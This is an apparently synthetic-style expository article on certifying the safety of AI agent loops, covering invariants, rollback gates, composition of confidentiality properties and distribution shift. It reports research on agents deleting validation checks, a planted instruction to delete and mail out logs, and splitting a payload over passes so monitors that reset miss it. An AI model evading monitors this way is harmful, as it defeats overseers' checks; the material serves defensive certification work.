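# Safety certificates for AI agent loops that feed their output back as input

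## What an agent loop is and what a certificate for one says

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing a file or running a command, and then receives the results. Most agents work in a loop. The model's output changes something (a document, a code base, a file of notes), the changed version becomes part of the model's next input, and the process repeats. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for users of its coding agent Claude Code, defines loops as "agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met".

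For certification, it is useful to define an *agent loop* slightly more broadly, as any system in which a model's output becomes part of its next input, either directly or through files, memory or tools. One trip round the loop is a *pass*. A *certificate* is a claim about the whole run, together with its assumptions and scope, and evidence that another person can check. A simple one might read, "The probability that this agent deletes a customer record in a run of at most 50 passes is below one in a thousand, provided that the database permissions don't change."

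Nobody has a general method for producing such certificates. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, says that researchers are producing safety mechanisms faster than the theory needed to compose and certify them, while companies already deploy agents in safety-critical settings. Researchers have proved some partial results and only measured others, and many of these results rest on assumptions that are hard to test.

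### The loop as a state update

The *state* is everything one pass hands to the next: the text in the model's context, files, stored memory, counters. Write s(t) for the state after t passes and s(0) for the state at the start. One pass is then

s(t+1) = F(s(t), o(t), r(t))

where o(t) is whatever arrives from outside during the pass, such as a web page or a user's message, and r(t) is chance, mainly the random sampling by which a language model picks its words. F is everything else: the prompt, the model, the tools and the rule for saving results.

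*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) uses a shorter form, a(t+1) = F(a(t)), where a is a text and F is a prompt template followed by a model call. F may also be a fixed series of calls (generate, criticise, revise) or a graph of calls with branches, but it is always a black box. The classical theorems about repeated maps require conditions that Tacheny says one cannot verify for a prompt, such as a limit on how sharply F responds to small changes. The longer form is better for safety work because it includes o(t), which an outsider can influence, and r(t), which can make two runs from the same start end differently.

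Parts of a loop's state are easy to overlook. Bolin (2026) describes what OpenAI's coding agent Codex carries forward in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. After each tool call, the software appends the result to the prompt, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The files the agent has edited also carry over. When the conversation grows past a threshold, the software replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it, and the state may lose details. A certificate that treats the conversation as the whole state does not cover harm carried forward through the files.

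A *pipeline* is simpler than a loop because its components run in sequence and no output returns to an earlier one. A system that transcribes a phone call, translates the transcript and files the translation is a pipeline. An engineer can certify it by showing, for each component in turn, that its output stays within what the next one can handle, and the argument is complete at the last component. A loop capped at 20 passes can be unrolled into a sequence of 20 copies of F, but the input to the twelfth copy is whatever the first eleven produced, and tests on ordinary starting inputs may provide little evidence of how F will handle it.

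### Three common loops

In the simplest loop, a model revises its own draft, and the draft is the whole state. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, ran this loop on ten security-critical pieces of C and Java code that reviewers had found free of vulnerabilities. They gave the model one of four kinds of instruction and fed each output back as the next input for ten passes, without human intervention. The code averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities per sample in the first passes and 6.2 in passes eight to ten. In one case, the model was told to make a memory-allocation function more efficient, and it removed the function's bounds checks on the first pass. The model was GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, so the rates don't describe current models.

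A coding agent has a richer state and gets some feedback from the world. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes three overlapping phases in which the agent gathers context, takes action and verifies the results, for instance by running tests. In Codex, as Bolin explains, the loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user, so the exit depends on the model's own output. A user can set a firmer condition, such as Anthropic's example of raising a web page's quality score to 90 and stopping after five tries. A second model checks the goal each time the first one tries to stop. Developers sometimes leave the limit out or put it in the wrong place. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 repositories of agent code and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 projects.

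A long-running agent with memory starts on a schedule or in response to an event, reads its notes, works, and writes new notes. Errors can arise in this loop without an outside source. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studies a store to which the agent can only add: the agent retrieves a wrong entry, relies on it and writes it down again, while correct entries can dilute the error but never remove it. Rewriting memories can also introduce errors. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), repeated consolidation increasingly changed the record of when an event had happened, or whether it had happened or was only planned. Giving a model a distorted memory in place of the correct one raised its failure rate on later questions by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. Hostile text can persist too. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan point out in *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem*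 (Schneier on Security, 2025) that if a conversation contains a planted instruction, a summary of it can too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that research focuses on writing and retrieving memories, with less work on rolling them back.

### A code-repair loop

One small loop will serve as the example throughout. A web application has some failing tests. It also has input-validation checks, pieces of code that reject malformed or hostile input before it reaches the database. On each pass:

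1. A model reads the current code and the failing tests and proposes an edit.
2. A gate screens the edit for removed input-validation checks.
3. If the gate accepts the edit, the edited code becomes the new code. Otherwise the old code stays.
4. The tests run. The loop ends when all of them pass, or after 20 passes.

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Of the proposed edits, 5% are unsafe, meaning they remove a check. The gate misses 10% of those, so it admits an unsafe edit on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%, of passes. 25% of passes finish the task. To begin with, these rates are the same on every pass, whatever happened earlier.

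*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related loop, in which models refine code over ten passes and a gate keeps the old version when every retry fails. In one case, a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted a function named validate_user_input. Two widely used static analysers (programs that inspect code without running it) reported no new problems, because the database queries still had a safe form.

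A *safety property* is a claim that something bad never happens, and any violation happens at an identifiable moment. In this example, "the code never lacks a validation check that it had at the start" is a safety property because, if it is false, some pass was the first to remove an original check. A *liveness property* is a claim that something good eventually happens, such as "all tests eventually pass". No finite number of failed passes can refute this, since the next pass might succeed. An *invariant* is a condition on the state that holds at the start and that every pass preserves. If "all the original checks are present" is an invariant, the safety property holds for a run of any length.

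A *checker* judges outputs inside the loop, and can be a set of tests, a static analyser, a proof checker or another model. The *gate* is the rule that lets an output into the state only if the checker accepts it, and otherwise keeps the old state. A gate that misses 10% of unsafe edits is one whose checker accepts 10% of them. The *per-pass failure rate* is the probability that a pass introduces a violation, given that none has occurred before. Here it is 0.5%.

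A *fixed point* is a state that a further pass leaves unchanged, such as a draft that the model returns word for word. A fixed point can be a bad state, such as an insecure program. A *contraction* is a map that multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most a constant less than one. Halving is a contraction. It takes 8 and 4, which are 4 apart, to 4 and 2, which are 2 apart. Some loops seem to settle, as Tacheny observed with repeated paraphrasing, but this observation doesn't prove that the loop is a contraction.

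A *contract* consists of an assumption about a component's input and a guarantee about its output that holds whenever the input meets the assumption. The test runner's contract might be that if the code compiles, the runner reports every failing test. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a fuller version for agents, with preconditions on the starting state, invariants, limits on things such as tool use and spending, and recovery actions. An agent breaches the contract if it breaks a hard constraint even once, but it may break a soft constraint if it recovers within a set number of turns.

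### Why a safe pass does not make a safe run

The simplest reason is that repeating a small risk makes a failure more likely. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Safety Does Not Compose* that a defence that works 95% of the time is more likely than not to fail at least once in fourteen passes, if its failures are independent.

The per-pass failure rate can also change, because it depends on the state. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave current agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, identical tasks in real C and C++ projects and varied only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. When that code was insecure, the share of secure solutions was 35.4% lower on average. The effect was much smaller, 3.4%, when agents wrote a new web application beside insecure ones, compared with writing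 it with no other applications present. The experiment tested single tasks rather than loops of many passes, but its results undermine any certificate that takes a failure rate measured on clean code, such as the 5% in the repair loop, and applies it to whatever code the loop has produced by pass 15.

Other harms build up over several passes, so no single pass contains them. Suppose the repair loop's gate compares each edit only with the previous version and lets a length limit on user input grow by up to half. A limit of 100 characters can then grow to more than 300,000 in 20 passes, although every edit was within the rule. Wu and colleagues note that an attacker can also exploit this gap deliberately by spreading a harmful payload over several passes, because common safeguards reset their record of risk at the start of each task while the agent's memory and work queue persist. They prove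 that if everything a monitor sees within the passes has the same joint distribution under attack as in honest work, the monitor raises the alarm equally often in both cases, however capable it is. To tell the two cases apart, it needs evidence from outside those observations. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security benchmark, found that attacks spread over several sessions were among its hardest settings for agents, since each step could look safe while the whole run went wrong.

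### Certain and probabilistic guarantees

Some guarantees hold on every run that meets their assumptions, regardless of chance. For example, a repair loop can be guaranteed to end within 20 passes if each pass finishes and the model cannot alter the counter. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) builds certificates of this type with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A certificate is valid only if Lean accepts the proof and the proof relies only on three standard axioms and a declared list of further assumptions. For agents, each action has conditions that must hold before and after it, and the proofs for individual actions chain together into a certificate for the whole sequence.

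A certificate guarantees only what its formal statement covers. In Koomullil's sandbox test, the proof-checked system blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions, against 28% for a list of forbidden commands; the written conditions did not cover the rest. Chen and colleagues tested a gate, built on a static analyser, that guaranteed the analyser's count of serious vulnerabilities would never rise, and it never did. Yet a separate model that reviewed the code found more hidden security defects at the end than at the start in 20.8% of gated runs, compared with 12.5% of runs without the gate. The reviewing model also makes mistakes, so these percentages are approximate.

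A probabilistic guarantee allows some chance of harm but bounds it. Bhardwaj and colleagues require that, with probability at least p, the agent breaks no hard constraint during the entire run. A similar-sounding but weaker guarantee, that the agent complies at each turn with probability at least p, permits a much riskier run. The repair loop satisfies the weaker guarantee with p = 99.5%.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, give the most complete recent example. They reduce the state to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files, and place a filter between the model and its tools that lists the calls allowed in each state. From logs of past runs, they estimate how each call changes the state, with a margin for error, and then compute the worst that any model behind the filter could do. The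 resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − δ, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most ε, where δ is the chance that the logs were misleading.

They tested the filter in a simulated file system with seven controllers (one script and six configurations of small language models). Each controller ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of these the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the filter, the worst controller ended 84.7% of its episodes in an unsafe state. With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes ended that way, which puts the average unsafe rate below 0.29% at 95% confidence. The main assumption is that the chosen facts capture everything about the past that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei say that logs can be used to refute this assumption but not to prove it. The guarantee also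 needs a complete list of what each tool call can return.

A certificate for the repair loop would have the same parts. The claim is that, with probability at least p, no original validation check goes missing at any point in the run. The assumptions are that the 5% and 10% rates hold on every pass and that the model can alter neither the gate nor the counter. The scope is this code base, this model and at most 20 passes. The evidence is the gate's source code and a record of edits that people have examined by hand. To fill in p and defend the rest, its author has to answer these questions:

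1. Which bad event does the certificate rule out, and does the property still capture the harm after many passes of feedback?
2. What shows that every pass preserves the property?
3. What makes the loop stop, and can the model interfere with it?
4. If repeated passes settle, on what do they settle?
5. Given the failure rate of one pass, how large can the risk of the whole run become?
6. How often does the checker err, and does the loop tend to find its errors?
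7. Can text from an untrusted source gain authority as it recirculates?
8. If the system contains several agents or nested loops, do their separate guarantees combine?
9. Can the loop change its own instructions or code, including the gate?
10. Which tests of the whole run support the claim, and what must the written certificate disclose?

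## Choosing a property that survives feedback

A certificate usually starts with evidence about components, such as a model's good score on a security benchmark or a trial in which the gate caught 90% of the unsafe edits. Whether that evidence supports a claim about the loop depends largely on the kind of property it concerns.

A *trace* is a record of every input and output at each step of one possible run. Whether a trace satisfies a safety or liveness property depends only on that trace. Confidentiality also depends on which other traces were possible. A failure rate is an average over many runs, and it changes with the mix of inputs.

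### Safety and liveness

In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) treats a system as the set of traces it can produce and, following Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, a property as the set of traces that satisfy it. A system has the property if all its traces are in that set, so removing possible behaviour from a system never breaks the property. Every such property is a safety property, a liveness property or a combination of the two. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, notes that general theories already exist for combining components that have these properties, though a loop needs special care where two components' assumptions depend on each other.

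Safety is the easier of the two to prove because an invariant is enough. But a rule that limits each pass separately may not limit the whole run, as the growing length limit showed. *Towards Compositional Feedback in Non-Deterministic and Non-Input-Receptive Systems* (Preoteasa and Tripakis, 2018) gives the example of a component that adds each input to a running total and fails if the total exceeds a limit. For a single step, only one number has to stay within the limit. Once the total feeds back, every partial sum of the input sequence has to. For an agent with a budget, the certificate should therefore show that total spending stays within the budget, so the state must include that total.

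Liveness guarantees are more fragile. Suppose a drafting agent always revises after it receives comments, and a reviewing agent always comments after it receives a draft. Both agents meet these guarantees even if nobody supplies a first draft and nothing happens. Once they have a first draft, they can still revise and comment forever without finishing the document.

Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that even a component that only listens can keep a message from being delivered. In their example, a sender has a message for a receiver that is ready to take it, but the receiver switches between ready and not ready as it interacts with the listener. A schedule can then give every component regular turns and still give the sender its turn only when the receiver is not ready. They avoid this by requiring every component to accept input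 at all times.

Replacing a liveness property with a deadline often helps when writing a certificate. For example, the liveness property "the loop eventually stops" can become "the loop stops within 20 passes", which is a safety property because starting a twenty-first pass would violate it.

### Confidentiality depends on sets of runs

Computer-security researchers studied feedback closely because they wanted to build secure networks out of components they had already verified. They divided events into *high* ones, which are confidential, and *low* ones, which an untrusted user can see. They then asked whether someone who sees only the low events can work out anything about the high ones. In an agent, the high inputs might be customer records and the low outputs public code changes.

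McLean shows that secrecy can't be a property of single traces. If a system can produce every conceivable trace, a low user learns nothing, because whatever they see is compatible with every possible secret. If we keep only the traces in which each high input reappears as a low output one step later, the low user can read every secret, even though the original system could also produce each of those traces.

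A coding agent can likewise leak information if it names each branch (a separate working copy of the code) after the first word of a private support ticket. Inspecting a single branch name would not expose the leak, because an agent that names branches at random, which reveals nothing, could have produced the same name.

Researchers have proposed several definitions of confidentiality. Four of them matter here:

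- *Separability*: any possible sequence of high events can occur together with any possible sequence of low events.
- *Noninference*: if you delete all the high events from a possible trace, the result is also a possible trace.
- *Generalized noninterference*: if you change the high inputs in a possible trace, you can always get another possible trace by adjusting only the high outputs. The low user would have seen the same thing.
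- *Generalized noninference*: for every possible trace, there is another with the same low events and no high inputs.

Separability is the strongest and generalized noninference the weakest. The other two are in between, and neither implies the other.

McLean then considers three ways to connect two systems. In a *product*, they run side by side without exchanging anything. In a *cascade*, the output of the first is the input of the second, as in a pipeline. In *feedback*, the second system's output also returns to the first. A user's input enters the first system, which sends something to the second, receives its reply and only then answers the user. An agent that calls a tool and reads the result before replying has this structure. If both systems have the property in the left-hand column, the combined system behaves as follows:

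| Property of both systems | Product | Cascade | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Noninference | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Generalized noninterference | Survives | Survives | May fail |
| Generalized noninference | Survives | Survives | May fail |

In a cascade, a property of one system generally survives if the other system has the same property or a stronger one. When a separable system and a noninference system form a feedback loop, the combined system satisfies noninference, provided it can also remain completely idle.

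The difference arises because all four definitions require certain traces to exist. Given two possible traces, there must be a third that combines, at least in part, the high events of one with the low events of the other. In a cascade, a combined trace is possible if the second system can accept what the first one sends. In feedback, the first system must also be able to accept the reply. This extra condition eliminates many traces, possibly including the one that would have hidden the secret.

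### A leak that neither component has

McCullough (1990) argued in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* for a property called restrictiveness, partly because it is preserved when systems are connected. Generalized noninterference is not always preserved, and McCullough's counterexample, which McLean analyses, shows why.

Two components handle confidential jobs. Each sends out one job for every job it receives. A low user can send a cancel request to the first component, which passes it on to the second. When a component handles the request, it always stays silent if it has a job in hand; otherwise, it may report "nothing to cancel" or stay silent.

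Neither component leaks by itself. If the low user sees "nothing to cancel", there may have been no job, or a job may have come and gone before the request. Silence is also compatible with both.

When the two components are connected in a loop, the first sends its jobs to the second, and the second sends them back. Let h be the number of jobs that have entered from outside, x the number the first component has sent to the second, and y the number the second has sent back.

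- The first component has no job in hand if h + y = x.
- The second component has no job in hand if x = y.
- Both can be true at once only if h = 0.

Assuming that jobs and requests move between the components instantly, a low user who sees both components report "nothing to cancel" therefore knows that no confidential job ever entered. In a cascade, the second component would instead send its jobs out of the system. The conditions would then be h = x and x = y, which one job can satisfy by passing through both components and leaving.

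McLean also calculates how much information can leak. If each component reports half the time when idle, and works so fast that by itself it is always idle when a request arrives, then neither component leaks anything on its own. In the loop, the low user sees two reports 25% of the time if there are no jobs. If one job is circulating and is equally likely to be in either component, the user never sees two reports and sees none 50% of the time. A malicious program with access to secrets can therefore signal to the low user by submitting a job or holding it back, leaking roughly a sixth of a bit per request.

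Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference always survives composition without feedback. In *How and why feedback composition fails* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1996), they proved that when every component satisfies generalized noninterference, feedback between two components is the only type of connection that can break that property. Someone checking a large system of such components can therefore concentrate on the cycles in its wiring diagram. Some of those cycles will be harmless. For example, McLean describes a component that repeats its low inputs and produces random high outputs, and two copies of it connected in feedback still satisfy generalized noninterference.

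### Ways to keep confidentiality in a loop

One remedy is to change how the components connect. Zakinthinos and Lee's 1995 paper gives a way to compose components that preserves noninterference even with feedback. Their 1996 paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for generalized noninterference to survive feedback, and a procedure for building a secure system from secure components.

Another option is to require more of each component. Johnson and Thayer's *forward correctability* requires that if you insert or remove a high input just before a low input, the component can make all the compensating changes after the low input. The second component in McCullough's example fails this test. If a job arrives just before the cancel request, the component can report "nothing to cancel" only by getting rid of the job before the request comes. Mantel showed that forward correctability is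 stronger than necessary, because you can drop the part about removing inputs and slightly relax the part about inserting them, and the resulting property still survives any composition.

Separability also survives feedback, but it rules out some useful systems. A log that copies public (low) events to a confidential (high) archive violates it, because low events influence high ones, even though no secret escapes. In *A General Theory of Security Properties*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1997) define a "perfect security property" that permits such a log. They prove that this property survives composition and that any weaker property lets some information about high events reach low users.

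The moment a component stops can also leak information. Many practical information-flow tools, such as Jif and JSFlow, enforce a condition that lets secrets affect whether a program makes progress. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show that this condition can fail when two programs run in parallel and each is guaranteed regular turns. If one program keeps sending public messages, for instance, the other's silence becomes noticeable. A stricter condition that forbids leaks through progress still holds when programs are combined this way.

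*Conservation of CSP Noninterference Security under Sequential Composition* formally proves that running components in sequence preserves noninterference if, among other things, confidential events can't affect whether the first component finishes successfully. A counterexample shows that this assumption is necessary. An agent that ends its loop early because of something in a private file would violate it.

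The simplest design may be one in which few components handle both secrets and public outputs. Mantel shows that a component with no confidential events satisfies all the basic confidentiality conditions he considers. A component with no publicly visible events satisfies most of them, and the rest under mild extra conditions. Engineers can then concentrate on the few remaining components. For an agent, this can turn confidentiality into a safety property, such as "the process that writes public code never reads customer records". That rule is stricter than necessary, but a single trace is enough to show a violation. The rule protects the records only if their contents can't reach the process by another route, such as a shared notes file.

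### Replacing a component with a stricter one

Engineers replace parts of a loop, so it matters whether a certificate still holds afterwards. One component *refines* another if it accepts every input the other accepts and, on those inputs, produces only outputs the other could have produced. Ideally, a refinement can replace the original anywhere. Preoteasa and Tripakis discuss an example in which the obvious way of modelling feedback violates this ideal.

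Component A receives two inputs, u and x, and can output any value v. Component A′ receives the same inputs but can only output a value v that differs from u. A′ is stricter, so it refines A. Suppose we connect v back to u and model the connection as the equation v = u. The loop built from A then has a solution for every x, but the loop built from A′ has no solution for any x, because v would have to both equal u and differ from it.

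Preoteasa and Tripakis offer two repairs. One treats the fed-back value as unknown at first and recalculates it until it settles. The loop is legal for a given input only if no possible calculation fails and every one that settles reaches a known value. Consider an AND gate (which outputs true only if both inputs are true) whose output feeds one of its own inputs. If the other input is false, the output settles on false. If the other input is true, the output remains unknown and the method rejects the loop. The method also rejects both loops in the example above. This preserves refinement but rules out A's loop, which had seemed to work.

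The other repair adds a delay, so each step's output becomes the next step's input. A′ then only has to change its value at every step, which is possible. Preoteasa and Tripakis prove that both repairs preserve refinement, and they checked all their results with the proof assistant Isabelle.

Agent loops already have this delay, because each pass works on the state that the previous pass left. But the theorem also requires the new component to be a refinement of the old one, and a new language model almost never is. Even if it scores higher on benchmarks, it will sometimes produce an output that the old model would not have. A gate is a better candidate, because if its specification allows it to reject any edit, a version that rejects more edits is a refinement.

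Even then, refinement preserves only properties of single traces. Suppose the new gate rejects certain edits only when a private file contains a particular name. It still refines the original, but anyone who can see the rejections may learn that the name is in the file.

### Failure rates when a loop makes its own inputs

Much of the evidence about language models consists of failure rates on a fixed set of test inputs. Let q(s) be the probability that a pass starting from state s introduces a violation. If testers draw starting states from a distribution μ(0), they measure the average of q(s) over μ(0). Each pass then changes the distribution of states, to μ(1) after the first pass, μ(2) after the second, and so on. The failure rate on pass t + 1 is the average of q(s) over μ(t), and tests on μ(0) may predict it poorly. This is *self-generated distribution shift*, in which the loop moves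 away from the test conditions without any change in the outside world.

Suppose that code in the repair loop is either tidy or tangled, and that the testers used only tidy code. On tidy code, the failure rate is 0.5% per pass, as before. On tangled code, the model's edits are unsafe five times as often and the gate is no better at catching them, so the rate is 2.5%. Each pass has a 10% chance of turning tidy code into tangled code, and nothing reverses this. If both kinds of code are equally likely to be finished on any pass, about 59% of the runs that reach the tenth pass without a violation are working on tangled code. The average failure rate across all the runs that reach that pass is about 1.7%, more than three times the rate the testers measured, although neither the model nor the gate has changed.

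The loop can also select for difficult cases. If tangled code takes longer to repair, runs that last ten passes will contain more of it than shorter runs. A test set of typical projects would then under-represent the cases on which the loop spends most of its time.

The numbers are invented, but experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest the effect is real. In those experiments, current agents wrote less secure code when similar code in the project was insecure. How far a particular loop drifts has to be measured.

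Pipelines have a milder version of this problem. A translator that performs well on clean text may do worse on a speech recogniser's output, but an engineer can collect that output and test the translator on it. An engineer can also collect states from later passes of a loop. But if the results lead the engineer to change the model or the gate, the new version will produce different states, which the old sample may no longer represent.

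A worst-case bound avoids the difficulty. If q(s) is at most 2.5% for every state that the loop can reach, the failure rate can't exceed 2.5% on any pass, whatever the mix of states. Baheri and Wei's filter similarly bounds the effect of each tool call separately in each simplified state. Nobody can examine every code base this way, so the certificate's author has to group states into a manageable number of types and defend the grouping. The alternative is to sample complete runs, so that the test inputs come from the loop itself. Statistical methods can correct for some shifts, but they need information about how the new inputs differ from the old.

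### Which results apply to language models

The theorems of McLean, Mantel, and Zakinthinos and Lee concern which behaviors are possible, not how likely they are, which limits their use for language models. With ordinary random sampling, a model gives almost every string of text at least a tiny probability. An agent could reveal a password 99% of the time and still satisfy generalized noninterference, because each of its outputs would also have been possible with a different password. Zakinthinos and Lee acknowledge that even a separable system can leak information through probabilities.

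For models, then, the table of surviving properties is only an analogy. It suggests where to look for leaks, but a certificate needs a claim about probabilities, and feedback complicates such claims too. Leakage is usually measured by treating a system as a simple noisy channel from secret to output. *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding* (Alvim, 2011) shows that this doesn't work when secrets and visible outputs influence each other during a run. The calculation then needs a channel with memory and feedback.

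A language model also has no dependable internal barrier between the confidential and public parts of its context. The classical theorems assume that someone has verified each component, and nobody can currently verify a large model in this sense. The theorems apply literally to the ordinary software around the model, such as the gate, the file permissions and the program that runs the tools, if that software meets their assumptions.

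The counterexamples apply more widely than the theorems. An agent loop can contain ordinary programs like McCullough's two components, so a loop is not guaranteed to be confidential even if each of its parts satisfies generalized noninterference.

For the repair loop, the safest choice is a safety property that compares the code with a fixed reference: "the current code contains every validation check on the list made before the first pass". Other claims need the treatment shown here:

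| Kind of property | In a pipeline | In a loop | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Carries over if each component can accept the previous one's output | Carries over if every pass preserves it from every reachable state | Define it on the whole state, including running totals |
| Liveness | Carries over if every component accepts its input and finishes | Components may wait for each other or continue forever | Replace it with a deadline |
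| Confidentiality | Generalized noninterference survives | Generalized noninterference may fail; separability and forward correctability survive | Keep secrets away from components with public outputs, or bound the leak in probability |
| Failure rate on fixed test inputs | Later components need tests on earlier components' output | The rate can change on every pass | Bound it for every type of reachable state, or sample whole runs |

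## Proving that every pass preserves safety

A run can contain far more passes than anyone could examine, but induction reduces the problem to a single pass. To prove a safety property of a loop, choose an invariant I and show three things:

1. The starting state s(0) satisfies I.
2. If a state satisfies I, the state after one more pass does too, whatever arrives from outside and whatever the model happens to sample.
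3. Every state that satisfies I is safe.

The first pass then starts in a state that satisfies I and ends in another state that satisfies I. The second pass starts from that state, so it also ends in one that satisfies I, and the same reasoning applies to every later pass, however long the run.

### Making the invariant strong enough

Step 2 is usually the hardest, because it has to cover every state that satisfies I. That includes states no real run would reach, unless I rules them out.

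Suppose the gate in the repair loop compares each edit with a list of the original validation checks, and that list is a file in the same repository. Let I be "the code contains every original check". If an edit deletes one line of the list and leaves the code alone, the new state still satisfies I. But on the next pass, the model can remove the corresponding check from the code, and the gate will accept the edit. To fix the proof, the engineer has to move the list somewhere the model can't change it and strengthen I to "the code contains every original check, and the list is complete".

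A condition that passes step 2 is *inductive*. A condition can hold throughout every real run without being inductive. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) gives an example in which two programs pass around four tokens, which we can treat as yes-or-no variables l1, r1, l2 and r2. All four start as true. At each step, l1 takes the old value of r2, r1 that of l1, l2 that of r1, and r2 that of l2. All four therefore stay true, so "l1 and l2 are true" always holds. But this condition isn't inductive, because it also allows a state in which r2 is false, and one step after that state l1 is false. "All four are true" is inductive, and it implies that l1 and l2 are true.

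When step 2 fails, the loop has a real fault if it can reach the state that caused the failure. Otherwise, the invariant needs another clause.

### The circular trap

In a large loop, proving a contract for each component is easier than analysing a whole pass at once. But the components feed each other, so each contract may assume what another guarantees. Suppose a coding agent and a formatting tool pass code back and forth, and each guarantees to keep every validation check as long as the code it receives has them all. If a check was missing at the start, it can stay missing forever without either component breaching its contract, because neither assumption was ever true.

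A good starting state solves this problem for some properties but not others. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows the difference with two processes. One repeatedly sets a variable c to the current value of d, the other repeatedly sets d to the current value of c, and both variables start at 0.

- *Always 0.* The first process guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d is always 0. The second guarantees the same for d, assuming it for c. Together they do keep both variables at 0.
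- *Eventually 1.* The first process guarantees that c eventually equals 1, assuming that d eventually does. The second guarantees the same for d, assuming it for c. Each contract is true, yet both variables stay at 0 forever.

"Always 0" is a safety property, so any violation happens at a particular moment. The first process to change its variable would break its guarantee while its assumption was still true. "Eventually 1" is a liveness property, which both processes can fail to satisfy without violating it at any particular moment, so there is no first violation to rule out.

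The argument for "always 0" depends on reading each contract to mean that the guarantee lasts at least one step longer than the assumption. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) defines this reading. For safety properties, it means that for every n ≥ 0, if the assumption holds in the first n states, the guarantee holds in the first n + 1.

When n = 0, nothing has been assumed yet, so each guarantee must hold unconditionally in the first state, which means c and d are both 0 there. Both guarantees then extend to the second state, then to the third, and so on. The same reading doesn't help with "eventually 1", because a 1 could still follow any finite run of zeros.

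The argument would fail under a weaker reading, in which the guarantee only has to last as long as the assumption. Both variables could then jump to 1 at the same instant without either process violating its specification, because each one's assumption would have failed. Abadi and Lamport point out that the stricter reading is no harder to implement, because a real component could exploit the weaker one only by reacting instantaneously. The built-in delay between an agent loop's passes prevents such a reaction.

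Their Composition Theorem extends this reasoning to any number of components. Roughly, it requires a proof that the components' guarantees, together with assumptions about the outside world, imply each component's assumption and the property wanted for the whole system. As of 1994, they had applied it only to toy examples. The theory is still developing. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) gives an abstract algebra for such proofs and leaves practical tools to future work.

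Circular rules can also fail to prove things that are true. Namjoshi and Trefler show this for two rules that engineers have used on large systems. One is Abadi and Lamport's, which can't prove a particular liveness property. The other can't prove the juggling example, because it doesn't allow the extra clauses about r1 and r2. Namjoshi and Trefler then give a circular rule that is *complete*, meaning that with suitable extra clauses it can prove every true property of the kind it covers. So if the contracts for an agent's components don't prove that the loop is safe, it may still be safe, and stronger contracts may be enough to prove it.

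### A gate with rollback

No one can currently prove a useful contract for a large language model, but a gate makes one unnecessary. Suppose the current state satisfies I and the model proposes a new state. If the checker accepts the new state, it satisfies I, because that is what the checker tests. If the checker rejects it, the loop keeps the current state, which already satisfies I. Step 2 therefore holds whatever the model proposes.

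Three conditions are needed:

1. **The checker decides the property exactly.** For safety alone, it is enough that the checker never accepts a state that violates I. Wrong rejections only slow the loop down. If the checker sometimes accepts a violation, the proof fails and only a probabilistic claim is left.
2. **Every effect passes through the gate.** If the model can change the state or the outside world by another route, the gate's decisions don't cover that change.
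3. **The loop cannot write to the gate.** This includes the checker, any list it consults and the saved copy of the old state. Loops that are meant to edit their own gate need a different argument.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this induction in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* for an agent whose actions go through a logic solver. They assume that the agent can't bypass the solver, that the model can't alter the safety rules, and that the formal description of an action matches what the action does.

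The check depends heavily on the last assumption. Their solver allows an action if the current state, the proposed action and the safety rules can all be true together, which shows only that the action is compatible with the rules. An action described as "pay the invoice", with no amount, would be compatible with a €100 limit because the invoice might be for €80. The check is sound only if the description settles every outcome that matters, so they require fixed parameters and model each action as having a single result. No attack succeeded in their two test scenarios, a money transfer and an attempt to smuggle data out of a company network, but they present these as illustrations, not statistical evidence.

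The gate enforces only its own acceptance rule, which may be weaker than it looks. *AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) describes a code generator that saves a snapshot before each repair and restores it unless the repair improves the test results. In a run on 200 programming tasks, it attempted 44 repairs and rolled back 14, and an audit found that all 14 rollbacks had restored the saved code and test results. Thirty of the repairs passed tests that the system had never seen. The rule first checks whether all tests pass, then compares the number of example tests passed, and only then considers anything else. A repair that fixes two examples and breaks one therefore counts as an improvement. The invariant is only that the number of passing examples never falls, so an example that passes now may fail after a later repair.

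### Effects that rollback cannot undo

Restoring a snapshot brings back files, but it can't recall a sent email. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, the system can cancel the hotel and the car, but it can't recall the confirmation if it has already been sent.

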